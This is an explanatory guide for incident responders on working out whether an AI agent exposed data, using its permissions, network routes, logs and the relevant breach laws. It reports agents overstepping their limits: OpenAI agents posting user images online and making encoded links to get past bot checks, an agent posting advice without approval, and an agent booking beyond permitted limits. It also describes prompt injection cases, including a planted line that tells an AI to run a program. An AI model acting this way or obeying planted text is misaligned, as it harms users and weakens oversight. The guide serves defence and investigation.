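# How to determine whether an AI agent exposed data, from its network access and tool permissions

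## What responders have to find out

An AI agent is an AI model, today nearly always a large language model, that works on a task in several steps by calling tools, which are functions such as a database query, a web fetch or an email sender. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle purchasing without a person directing each step. This work requires access to data, and many of the same tools can also send data out of the company. When an agent has read sensitive records and then done something unexpected, responders, the people who investigate security incidents, have to find out whether the records reached anyone who should not have them. They work from the permissions and network limits that applied to the agent, and from the logs of its activity.

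Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an agent incident should contain. They point out that an agent incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, while a failure in a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output. Responders therefore have to reconstruct the sequence before they can judge any one step.

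### How an agent acts

An agent's model can only request actions, which other software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the usual cycle. An application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the input format for each. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. The application's code then carries out the request, for example by running a query or sending an email, and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then either makes another request or gives its final answer.

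The model receives a tool's description and output but not its code, so the model's account of events would leave out any copy of the data that the tool sent elsewhere. Responders also need to find out where each tool ran. Most tools run in the organisation's own application, but Anthropic runs web search, web fetch and code execution for Claude on its own servers, where one request from the application can trigger several searches before a reply comes back. Traffic from those tools starts in Anthropic's network and may never cross the organisation's firewall.

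A model's context is all the text it has before it when it chooses an action: the user's message, the developer's standing instructions, documents, and earlier tool results. Outside material enters the same context as legitimate instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In an example from *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's description file, which the user may never see, telling any AI to download and run a program. The assistant reads the file, the line becomes part of its plan, and it runs the program with its command-line tool.

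### Whose accounts it uses

A database grants access to accounts, so an agent has to use one by presenting a token, a string of characters that the database accepts as proof of permission. The token may belong to a particular employee's account, which lets the agent open whatever that employee can, or to an account set up for the agent alone, with its own permissions. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to state which identity the agent used for each tool call, because this helps distinguish poor account management from a deliberate attempt to bypass the access controls.

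Practice here is unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, still lists as open questions how an agent should prove its authority for an action and how to tie that action back to a human's approval.

The user account named in the log can also mislead responders. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted account performed every action.

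In another of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that sorts support tickets relies on permission decisions cached at start-up for functions that should require a fresh check each time. Responders therefore need to find out the agent's effective permissions, meaning what its accounts and tokens allowed at the time of the incident, even if the documentation differed.

### How traffic leaves, and what a log is

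An outbound route is any path by which data can leave the organisation's control, including through tools that weren't designed to send data. For example, a web fetch tool is meant for reading pages, but its requests can also carry data out.

Organisations often route an agent's web traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards requests and can refuse some of them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, code runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. It can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which restricts the domains it may contact. Anthropic warned users in 2025 documentation that the proxy does not otherwise inspect traffic, so a proxy of this kind can log where a request went but not what it contained.

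Before a computer contacts a website by name, it normally looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. The lookup is itself network traffic and needs its own record. AWS's *Network architecture*, which documents a sample system on Amazon's cloud, describes DNS query logs, which cover the lookups, and flow logs, which cover connections between numerical addresses. A program that connects directly to a numerical address needs no lookup, so responders who checked only the DNS logs would miss the connection.

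A log is a record that a system writes as events happen, normally with the time of each. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent's activity log as a record of all inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. It includes prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning text, and the actions it took. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, in its advice on incidents in systems built on language models, recommends that organisations log every tool call with its parameters, its target system and the size of the data returned.

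The Australian Signals Directorate notes that tools may operate outside what the agent's operators monitor. When they do, even a complete activity log contains only the request to the tool, and any record of what the tool did is in another system, if it exists at all. The useful measure is log coverage, the share of outbound routes and of the incident's time span for which reliable records exist.

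### Three questions

Responders have to answer three questions, and each draws on different evidence.

- **What could the agent have sent, and to whom?** The answer comes from effective permissions and network limits. It is the agent's reach: the set of recipients to which it could have sent a given piece of data after reading it.
- **What did it send?** Here the evidence is the record of tool calls and traffic, and the answer is only as good as the log coverage.
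- **Why did it act as it did?** For this responders need the context, along with the sequence of actions that followed.

Responders can easily mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another. An agent can usually reach far more than it uses. Pustozerova and colleagues list the tools available to an agent separately in a report from the tools it actually invoked, and compare the gap to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. Similarly, hidden instructions in a document show that somebody tried to steer the agent, but not whether the agent complied or whether any data left.

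Responders also need separate words for two things that may have happened to the data, exposure and exfiltration. Exposure means that data became available to someone not authorised to have it, whether or not anyone is known to have looked. Exfiltration means that data was transferred out of the organisation's control without authorisation. The law has its own separate test for a breach.

Responders have to find out whether the cause was manipulation, a mistake or overreach. In manipulation, someone steered the agent through prompt injection or deceptive requests. In a mistake, nobody steered the agent wrongly, but it misread the task, the data or the effect of its action. In overreach, the agent knowingly exceeded its authority to complete its task, without anyone steering it to do so. To tell these apart, responders need evidence about what shaped the agent's choices, which a traffic record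 alone does not provide.

So "was it a leak or a prompt injection?" is a badly formed question, though a natural one to ask in the first hour. The triage list of the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre avoids the trap. It tells responders to classify a report as "one (or more)" of five types:

- data exposure
- prompt injection or manipulation
- abuse of the agent or its tools
- an exploit of the way other software handles the model's output
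- a supply chain issue, such as a compromised plugin

The list mixes outcomes with causes and methods. This works for triage because responders can tick a second box without unticking the first, though it would be a flaw in a scientific taxonomy.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, belongs in at least two of the boxes, with manipulation as the cause and exposure as the result. Ezell and colleagues report that an email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal private information without the user doing anything. They add that the public advisories describe what happened but omit the details that would show how and why the agent complied.

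Data exposure and manipulation can also occur separately. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a malfunctioning tool can leak data with no attacker involved. Its guidance also describes a hypothetical malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The insider has manipulated the agent without exposing any data, although the company has lost records it might need for its next investigation.

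Some incidents involve neither an attacker nor leaked data. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on press reports of an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agency described an agent reaching its goal in an unintended way, and mentioned no attacker or leaked data.

### An invented case

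The following case is invented. Its figures are small enough to work through by hand.

A company runs a support agent, which works from 14:00 to 14:40 one afternoon. The agent can do five things:

- read support tickets
- query a customer database
- fetch any public web page, through a proxy that logs the requests
- send email, to company addresses only
- run code in a sandbox that the documentation describes as offline

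During those forty minutes the proxy logs 212 requests, three of them to an address that has never appeared in the company's records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent starts work |
| 14:05 | It reads a ticket that contains hidden instructions |
| 14:10 | The proxy logs a 2 kB request to the new address |
| 14:12 | A database query returns 1,200 customer records of about 400 bytes each |
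| 14:20 | The proxy logs an 8 kB request to the new address |
| 14:21 | The proxy logs another 8 kB request to the new address |
| 14:40 | The agent stops |

The query result comes to about 480 kB (1,200 × 400 bytes). The company kept no log of the sandbox's DNS lookups.

The ticket alone justifies opening the case under prompt injection on the triage list. The customer records and the three requests also justify opening it under data exposure, but only provisionally, because an agent that is allowed to fetch any public page will sometimes contact a new address. Confirming one would not confirm the other, since the agent might have ignored the ticket and contacted the new address for an ordinary reason, or followed the ticket's instructions without sending any customer records.

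The missing DNS log matters because the name in a lookup can contain data. If the sandbox could make lookups, data could leave through them, whatever the documentation said. For example, the security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that the "Sandbox" mode of an AWS code-running tool, which AWS had advertised as completely isolated, still allowed DNS queries to the public internet. BeyondTrust has since reported that data can no longer leave that way.

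### The order of work

Responders have to stop ongoing harm without waiting for any of the three answers. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts containment before scoping and matches the action to the suspected type of incident: cut off the affected data source for an exposure, block the malicious document for an injection, or revoke the agent's tokens for tool abuse.

Responders first decide what would count as an exposure, since that determines which facts they need. They then secure the evidence, because some of it lasts only a short time, and judge which records they can trust. Next, they map every route by which the agent could have sent the data and check that the documented network limits were actually enforced.

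After mapping the routes data could have taken, responders determine whether any data left, which data, and how much. Without the map, they could mistake an empty proxy log for evidence that no data left, when it went by another route. Next they investigate the cause, though they can reach a finding on exposure while the cause is still uncertain. Finally, they state what they found, note the gaps in the evidence that limit their findings, and act on those findings.

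## What counts as an exposure

People use the word "leak" for anything from a coding agent that read a password file to a customer list for sale on a criminal forum. Responders need something narrower before they open the logs, and they can test for an exposure in three parts:

1. **Which data?** Responders name the records or files, down to the fields, in the form in which they arrived.
2. **Which recipient?** This includes everyone who could open the data, whoever the agent meant it for.
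3. **Did that recipient have authorisation?** Someone entitled to decide must have approved this recipient for this data.

If even one recipient could read the data without authorisation, there was an exposure.

Responders can misidentify who could see the data if they go by what the agent was trying to do. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* describes cases that the firm Glow Security calls PixelLeak. Developers had asked coding agents to show that a visual change to software worked. GitHub, where the developers kept their code, lets people attach images for reviewers through a web browser, but the agents worked from a command line and could not use that feature, so they put the screenshots in new public repositories. The agents meant the images for a colleague who was allowed to see them, but anyone on the internet could open them. Glow found more than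 13,000 such screenshots from more than 300 companies, including one set that showed a utility company's billing records.

Authorisation is also different from effective permission, which is what the agent's accounts technically allowed. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case, observed by the security company NordLayer, in which an employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from their employer's internal documentation. The official connection appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether a new access token would provide another way in, and it did. The employee may well have had the right to read the pages, but the working token doesn't show whether anyone had approved giving them to the assistant and to the company that runs its model.

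Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, used a similar division when they tested whether agents handle sensitive data reliably. They looked at awareness of the data, such as whether something is a password, and awareness of the audience, such as whether it is internal or external. However, an outside contractor can be authorised to see data that an employee is not.

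### Access, transfer and acquisition

Any of five events can lead someone to report a leak. The table shows what each would look like for the invented support agent, which read 1,200 customer records at 14:12 and contacted an unfamiliar address before and after doing so.

| Event | Meaning | What the company knows so far |
|---|---|---|
| Access by the agent | The agent read the data | Established: the query returned the records |
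| Transfer | Data moved from one system to another, with or without authorisation | Established between the database and the model; unproven for the new address |
| Exposure | Data became available to someone without authorisation | Unproven |
| Exfiltration | Data left the organisation's control without authorisation | Unproven |
| Confirmed acquisition | Evidence shows that an unauthorised person obtained the data | No evidence |

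These events don't always depend on one another. An agent can give the wrong employees access to a folder, which exposes the data without moving it. It can also send an encrypted file to a stranger who doesn't have the key, which exfiltrates the data without exposing it.

Access by the agent itself is the hardest to classify. If an agent reads salary files that nobody approved for its task, responders still have to determine which people could then see the text, because the agent is software. The user may have seen it in the agent's answer, and the model's provider may have received it. Colleagues who can read the agent's activity log may also have access to a copy, since a complete log contains whatever the tools returned. If all of those people were authorised to see the text, the agent's access was unauthorised but did not expose the data.

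### The legal definitions

A company can have an exposure in this sense without a legal breach, and vice versa. Its lawyers need the facts in a form that fits each law, because the incident's classification under that law determines whether notification deadlines apply.

Article 4(12) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, defines a "personal data breach" as a breach of security that accidentally or unlawfully leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. This definition is broader than exposure, because an agent that deletes the only copy of a customer list may have caused a personal data breach without showing the list to anyone. It is also narrower, because personal data means information about an identified or identifiable person, which normally excludes source code and most passwords that one machine uses to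 log in to another.

The US health-privacy rule applies to health information held by organisations such as hospitals and insurers, and by the companies that work for them. According to eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, the online text of the federal regulation, any acquisition, access, use or disclosure that the privacy rules do not permit counts as a breach by default. The organisation can rebut this by demonstrating a low probability that someone compromised the information. Its risk assessment has to cover at least four factors:

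- the nature and extent of the information, including how likely it is that someone could re-identify the patients
- who the unauthorised person was
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed the information
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

Under this rule, the insurer bears the burden of proof, so missing logs weaken its case. If it knows a disclosure took place but has no record of who opened the file, it will struggle with the factor on whether anyone viewed the data.

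An unfamiliar address in a proxy log is not enough by itself to trigger the presumption. But if the support agent's 1,200 records were patient records, and it queried them because of the hidden instructions in the ticket, a regulator could argue that the query itself was an impermissible access. The company would then face the presumption before anyone had shown that any data left.

The rule has three exclusions. The first covers unintentional access by someone inside the organisation, in good faith and within the scope of their authority. The second covers inadvertent disclosure between two people in the same organisation who are both allowed to see such information. Neither applies if someone then uses or discloses the information improperly. The third covers disclosure where the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have retained the information. The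 first exclusion refers to a "workforce member or person", so a hospital relying on it would have to argue that an agent's reading counts as access by the employee it was working for.

Companies outside the rule may still have similar duties. HHS, the US health department, notes that the Federal Trade Commission enforces comparable provisions for vendors of personal health records and their service providers.

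US state breach laws differ on what an unauthorised person must have done. Florida's law covers unauthorised access to personal information. California's general breach law covers unauthorised acquisition that compromises the information, and New York's covers both. These laws apply to listed kinds of information, typically a name together with details such as a social security number or medical information. Florida and California exclude good-faith access or acquisition by a company's own employees, provided no misuse follows.

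An invented example shows how much the definitions can differ. A health insurer has members in Europe, Florida and California. Its agent mistakenly emails a former supplier a link to a list of 300 members' names and diagnoses. The list opens in a viewer that shows 25 members to a page and blocks downloads. The viewer's log shows that the supplier looked at the first page for 20 seconds and never opened the second. The insurer cancels the link, and the supplier confirms in writing that he kept nothing.

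| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three-part test | Exposure | The supplier could open all 300 records without authorisation |
| GDPR | Personal data breach | An unauthorised person gained access, and the accident is no excuse |
| US health-privacy rule | Breach, unless the insurer rebuts the presumption | The supplier viewed diagnoses, but the insurer cut off the link and has his assurance |
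| Florida | Breach | Access is enough |
| California | Arguably no breach | On this evidence the supplier saw the data but did not acquire it |

The California result is the least certain of these, because the supplier could have photographed his screen, and a lawyer might argue that reading a diagnosis counts as acquiring it. Either way, the insurer should record that 300 members' data was available and that the supplier had 25 members' data on his screen. Its lawyers can then apply the number that fits each definition. If the responders write only "300 records breached", they make the legal decision for the lawyers and leave out how many members' data was on the screen.

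### Data visible to the wrong colleagues

In March 2026, an agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure without sending the data anywhere. The Information, citing internal messages and an incident report, wrote that a Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum and a software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval.

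According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, a Meta employee acted on an AI agent's advice and opened large amounts of data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gives the duration as nearly two hours and calls the advice inaccurate. According to Knowles (2026), *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, an internal agent answered a routine query with the steps that made the data visible. The accounts differ on how the advice came about and whether the agent published it unasked. They agree that an engineer made the change and that the data included sensitive company and user information.

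The disagreement matters for identifying the cause, but not for deciding whether there was an exposure. Meta employees had unauthorised access to sensitive data for about two hours, which counts as an exposure. Nothing in these accounts suggests exfiltration, because the recipients were inside the company.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". This is compatible with the data having been exposed, if Meta means that nobody misused what they could see. Meta's statement does not establish whether any unauthorised employee opened the data, which Meta would need its access records to show. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, which shows how seriously it took the event but is not evidence that anyone opened the data.

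Responders who checked only the agent's network connections would have missed this incident. The agent's only relevant output was text, and a person with the necessary access exposed the data by acting on it. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". To find this kind of exposure, responders have to identify who acted on the agent's advice and check what they changed.

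### Images behind unlisted links

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* quotes the company as having found 53 instances "to date", so 53 is a minimum. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training.

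The agents had access to the images as part of OpenAI's normal training process, but the transfer to an image host was outside that process. Users who leave the training setting on have agreed that OpenAI may use their images to improve its models, but not that an image host may receive them. OpenAI accepts this, and calls the transfer "not an appropriate use of this data" in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026).

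The links were unlisted. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* explains that the images were on publicly accessible services but not necessarily displayed or indexed. An unlisted link makes a stranger less likely to find an image, but anyone who has the link can open it, and the hosting company has the file in any case. The posting is therefore both an exposure and an exfiltration. The public repositories in PixelLeak were easier to stumble on, so more strangers probably found those screenshots, but the result of the three-part test is the same.

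OpenAI has reported no confirmed case of a viewer acquiring the images. To confirm or rule out such a case, responders would want the hosting sites' records of who requested each image. They would also need to know how long each image was up, but OpenAI declined to say when its agents posted them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. Most of the images were down by the time of the disclosure, but the rest were still available, so their exposure was continuing.

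It is harder to say whether this was also a personal data breach under the GDPR, because that depends on what the images show. OpenAI removes account details before training, and a filter then strips out names, contact details and account numbers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* reports that, according to the company, it could no longer link the images to the original users. PetaPixel reports that OpenAI gave this as the reason it could not notify them.

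But that only describes what OpenAI can do with its own records. A neighbour can recognise a face in a photograph without ever having seen the account it came from, and a picture of a letter can identify someone if the filter missed a name on it. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that identifying information might survive the process. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or came from an image generator. A responder would have to look at all 53 images, which are few enough to check by hand.

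Oreskovic (2026) adds in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that it was unclear whether the postings were part of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could conclude that its agents had exposed the images without answering that question.

### When a model provider is an authorised recipient

When an agent's model runs on another company's servers, the agent sends data outside the organisation every time it reads a file, because the provider receives the file's text as part of the context. Responders can't ignore these transfers, but they also can't count every one as an exposure, because nearly every session would then be an incident.

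NordLayer's other published case shows the difficulty. According to TechRadar, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for one access token, but the file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs read and which often include passwords.

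It doesn't seem rare for coding agents to send secrets to their providers. In a small test for a personal blog, Roleke put a logging server between coding agents and their providers and planted realistic secrets in six software projects. When one of the prompts asked the agents to look around the code and help with the setup, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run.

Roleke calls each of these a leak. So did NordLayer's assistant, which wrote "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and advised replacing them. The remark is useful evidence that the assistant had read the secrets, but not that the provider lacked authorisation, because that depends on agreements the assistant has probably never seen.

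Responders have to look at those agreements, checking first whether the organisation has a contract with this provider and whether the session ran under that contract or under an employee's personal account. OpenAI, for example, leaves business data out of training unless an administrator opts in, while consumers have to opt out. Its privacy policy lists prompts and uploaded files among the personal data it collects. An employee who gives company files to an agent through a personal account may therefore have added a recipient that the employer never approved, with wider rights to use the data than a business contract would give it. The 53 images came from consumer data of this kind.

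Even with a contract, a provider is authorised to receive only the kinds of data that both the contract and the company's internal approval cover. For example, a company may have approved a provider for source code but prohibit production passwords from ever leaving its own systems. The provider is then authorised to receive most of the project, but not the configuration file that contains those passwords. The provider's rules on storing the text, and on which of its staff can read it, also affect how serious the exposure is.

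TechRadar's account gives no details of the contract in the NordLayer case, so the finding depends on what the company approved. If the approval covered everything in the project, the assistant made ten authorised transfers of badly stored passwords. If it excluded passwords, the assistant exposed them to the provider. The ten transfers would then count as one exposure, because each sent the same file to the same recipient. That exposure would also include the environment variables. The company should replace the passwords in either case, since that takes less time than establishing whether the transfers were authorised.

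The answer to "which data?" should include what the data unlocks. Anyone who obtained a token for a human resources system could have used it to open records about every employee. The token itself is not information about any employee, so a responder who applied the GDPR definition to the token alone might not investigate further. The responder also has to check that system for logins.

### Public data and encrypted data

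If an agent sends public data to an address that nobody recognises, that isn't an exposure, because everybody is already authorised to see the data. Constantin reports one such case, in which OpenAI's agents posted public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online.

Responders should still check what the choice of data reveals. If a bank's agent asks an outside service for six years of one company's public filings, the filings are harmless, but the request may reveal which company the bank's client wants to buy. In that example, the confidential data is the choice of company, and the outside service is not authorised to receive it.

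Strange traffic can also contain no company data. Oreskovic describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's agents had created nearly a million shortened web links in July, each containing a small piece of encoded information. Combined, the pieces could work as a computer program meant to help the agents get past tests that block automated visitors. In a traffic log, this would look much like exfiltration. Responders would have to decode the links to learn what data they contained.

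If an agent sends a stranger an encrypted file and the stranger can't get the key, the agent has exfiltrated the data but not exposed it. The data has left the organisation's control but has not become available to anyone. If the key later becomes available to the stranger, the exposure begins then.

The laws treat encryption differently. The US health-privacy rule requires notification for "unsecured" information, meaning information that has not been made unreadable to unauthorised people by an approved method. California's law generally excludes encrypted information unless the unauthorised person also acquired the key. Under the GDPR, strong encryption can exempt a company from telling the people affected, but the incident may still count as a breach.

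In an agent incident, data described as encrypted was often readable at the point where it could be exposed. Many databases encrypt what they store but decrypt it for any account with permission, so the agent receives readable text. Web traffic is normally encrypted in transit, but the receiving site decrypts it. An agent may also encode data so that it fits in a web address. The result looks encrypted, but anyone can decode it without a key. If the agent did encrypt the file before sending it, responders need to check whether it also sent the key. NordLayer's assistant, for example, had read every environment variable on the machine, and developers often keep keys there.

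## Securing the evidence and judging which records to trust

If an agent sent a stranger an encrypted file, responders can tell only from the records whether it also sent the key. Some of those records exist only while the agent is running. Responders have to preserve them and also stop the agent from doing more harm. These aims conflict in the first few minutes, because the quickest way to stop an agent is to shut it down, which erases whatever its program held in working memory.

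### The first hours

Practitioners disagree about whether to shut the agent down immediately. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents* recommends using a kill switch at once and confirming that the process has ended, because an agent can perform hundreds of actions per minute. AI Investigations (2026), a small playbook with no named author, recommends revoking the agent's credentials and then suspending its process, which pauses the program and keeps its memory intact.

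Suspending an agent stops it from acting while its session is copied. At 200 actions a minute, an agent left running could take 600 more actions during a three-minute copy. Shutting the agent down also stops it, but can do damage. Amazon Web Services (2026) warns in a slide deck that killing an agent "corrupts downstream state". For example, the agent might be killed after charging a customer's card but before recording the order. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* reserves full shutdown for cases where letting the agent continue would do more harm than losing the evidence.

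If responders can cut the agent's access within a minute or two, this order works for most incidents:

1. Block the agent's outbound traffic and revoke its tokens.
2. Suspend its process and any sandbox it is using.
3. Copy the context, the agent's memory, the sandbox and the permission settings.
4. Extend the retention of logs, including those at outside services.
5. Only then repair, restart or delete anything.

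If they can't cut its access that quickly and data may still be leaving, they should shut it down and accept the loss.

Responders should revoke a token at the service that accepts it, because deleting it from the agent's machine won't disable any copies the agent may have made elsewhere. Some services keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, so responders need to check that the revocation worked. They should disable the agent's account rather than delete it, because deletion may also remove its settings and history.

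Blocking all outbound traffic interrupts the agent's legitimate work. Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* suggests disabling one capability instead of the whole system. This keeps the service running, but it only helps if responders know which capability sent the data. If they suspect an exposure but haven't mapped how data could leave the system, a full block is safer, and they can lift it later.

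Suspending the agent doesn't stop work it has already handed to something else, such as a scheduled job, a second agent or a tool on the provider's servers. Responders have to find and stop those separately. They also need to copy the session soon, because a hosting service may delete an idle sandbox.

Responders shouldn't question the agent yet. AI Investigations warns that the agent's answer would contaminate the record. Both a question typed into the live session and the reply become part of the context. Responders can question a copy later.

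Roval AI says the most common mistake in agent incidents is fixing the problem before preserving the evidence. Restarting the agent, updating the model or clearing the context can destroy that evidence.

### What to copy

Responders need the context as the model received it, including the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls. In long sessions, the software around the model often replaces older messages with a summary to save space. The current context may then lack a relevant document, which responders have to recover from the activity log.

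An agent's memory consists of notes it saves in one session and reads in later ones. An attacker can plant instructions there, and the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has a separate playbook for this. Other sessions may share the memory and keep overwriting it, so Agent Axiom suggests temporarily pausing writes to it.

The copy of the sandbox should include its files and running processes. If the agent wrote and ran a script there, the sandbox may hold the only copy of the script.

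Responders need to copy the permission settings before changing them. The copy should cover account roles, token permissions, enabled tools and the proxy's list of permitted sites. Agent Axiom recommends preserving both the destinations the rules allowed and the network path the traffic took, which may differ. Roval AI adds the exact model version, since a label such as "latest" can point to a different model a week later.

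Responders should compute a hash for each copy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If a later hash matches the first, the copy hasn't changed since they made it, though the original may still have been inaccurate.

### Extending retention

AI Investigations gives an order for collecting evidence: the live session, the process's memory, local files, the AI provider's logs, the tools' own records, and finally anything the agent left elsewhere. It also warns that a provider may keep its logs for 30 days or less, so responders should sometimes depart from this order and secure whatever expires first. If an agent acted on 3 September and responders hear of it on 1 October, a provider that keeps logs for 30 days will delete the records of that action in two days, whereas the files on a disconnected laptop can wait.

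When asking an outside service for its records, responders should name the accounts, the time span and any request identifiers. Asking reveals the incident to an outsider before the company understands it. If the recipient of the data may be the attacker, asking would also warn them, so responders may do better to approach the recipient's hosting provider.

Longer retention also leaves more copies of sensitive data. A saved context from the hypothetical support agent would contain 1,200 customer records. Responders should protect the evidence at least as strictly as the customer database.

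### What each record proves and misses

The model's inputs and outputs show what the agent had read when it acted and what it asked its tools to do. A prompt injection will normally appear in these records, but a firewall log won't contain one, as RockCyber points out. The records can't show whether a tool carried out the request.

For organisations that consider full prompts too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping a redacted version, or a hash with the time, user and model. Responders can use a hash to confirm that a prompt they found elsewhere is the one the agent received, but they can't recover the text from it, so the hash is of little use if nobody has another copy.

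A tool-call log shows which tools the application ran, and a good one also records the parameters and whether the call succeeded. Responders need to know what "success" means for each tool. For an email sender, it may mean only that the mail server accepted the message. The log doesn't record anything a tool did beyond the request.

Network and audit logs come from the systems that the tools used:

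| Record | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy log | Which site received a request, when, and how much data went out | Usually the content, unless the proxy decrypts traffic; anything that bypassed the proxy |
| DNS log | Which names a machine looked up, including any data inside the names | Connections straight to a numerical address; lookups through a server that the company doesn't log |
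| Network-flow log | Which addresses exchanged traffic, when and how much | The content; the site's name, if many sites share an address |
| Cloud audit log | Which account changed a permission or created a resource | Often the reading of individual files, unless someone turned that on |
| Database audit log | Which account ran which query, and when | Usually the rows that came back, and where they went next |

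If the database log doesn't include the rows a query returned, responders can run the query again on a backup from the same day. The result is reliable only if the relevant records didn't change between the backup and the incident.

The AI provider may hold a second copy of the model's inputs and outputs, along with records of any tools that ran on its servers. It may also monitor for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, shows how a customer can retrieve a safety alert with its reason and a response identifier. Responders can use the identifier to find the step in their own log. The absence of an alert proves little, because no monitor catches everything. The provider's records also won't show what the customer's own tools did after the model requested an action.

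The recipient's logs are often the only evidence of whether anyone opened the data. A file host, for example, may log the time and network address of every download, but it can't log copies people make afterward. The recipient may also refuse to share its logs, or have reasons to falsify them.

### What the standards record

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the fields in software activity records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to AI models and tools. A span records one operation, including when it started and ended. The span for a tool call can include the tool's name and a call identifier, which responders can use to match the model's request with the application's execution of it. Some spans also include a conversation identifier, which links the steps of a session.

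By default, these records leave out tool arguments and results, which a developer has to turn on. OpenTelemetry also advises software makers not to capture instructions, model inputs or model outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. A company that kept the defaults could have a span showing that its agent used the web fetch tool at 14:20, but not the address it contacted or the text it sent.

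Developers who want the content can record it in the span or store it separately and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, since the store can have its own access controls. The page has only a to-do note about a common way to write those references, so responders may have to learn how each product links its spans to the stored content.

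Spans can also be missing. Automatic recording doesn't cover every tool, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add recording themselves for tools that their own code runs. Many systems also keep only a sample of their spans to save money, so responders should find out the sampling rate before they draw conclusions from a missing span.

The conventions cover authorisation less well. TinyFish points out that they identify which software ran, while an auditor also wants to know who authorised it and under what constraints. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's list fills part of this gap by including any changes to permissions and whether a person approved each tool call.

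Field names are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), the conventions had "Development" status in May 2026, and every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI. Release 1.37, for example, renamed the field for the model's provider. Software that already used an older version keeps the old names by default, so responders who search for only the new name will miss that software's records.

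### What Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping

Ezell and colleagues prefer the opposite default. They want developers, and the companies that deploy agents, to store complete activity logs. They distinguish between what belongs in an incident report and what an organisation should retain for investigators who ask:

| Subject | In the report | Retained, and shared on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that contain nothing sensitive | Complete logs, with times and identifiers for the session, the anonymised user and the model or component |
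| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, harmless settings | Documentation of training and design, and a change log for each new version |
| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, available data and access requirements | Actions the agent took or attempted, data it received, errors, how it gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The last row is especially useful in an exposure case. An agent may have used a customer's credentials, the developer's credentials, or an account it created itself, and each would give it access to different data. Comparing a tool's state before and after a call can reveal a change that the call itself doesn't show, such as a private folder becoming public.

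Ezell and colleagues warn that even a full activity log can omit relevant facts. They give the example of a browser agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show that the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Users may know about this, so investigators should ask them about accounts and settings.

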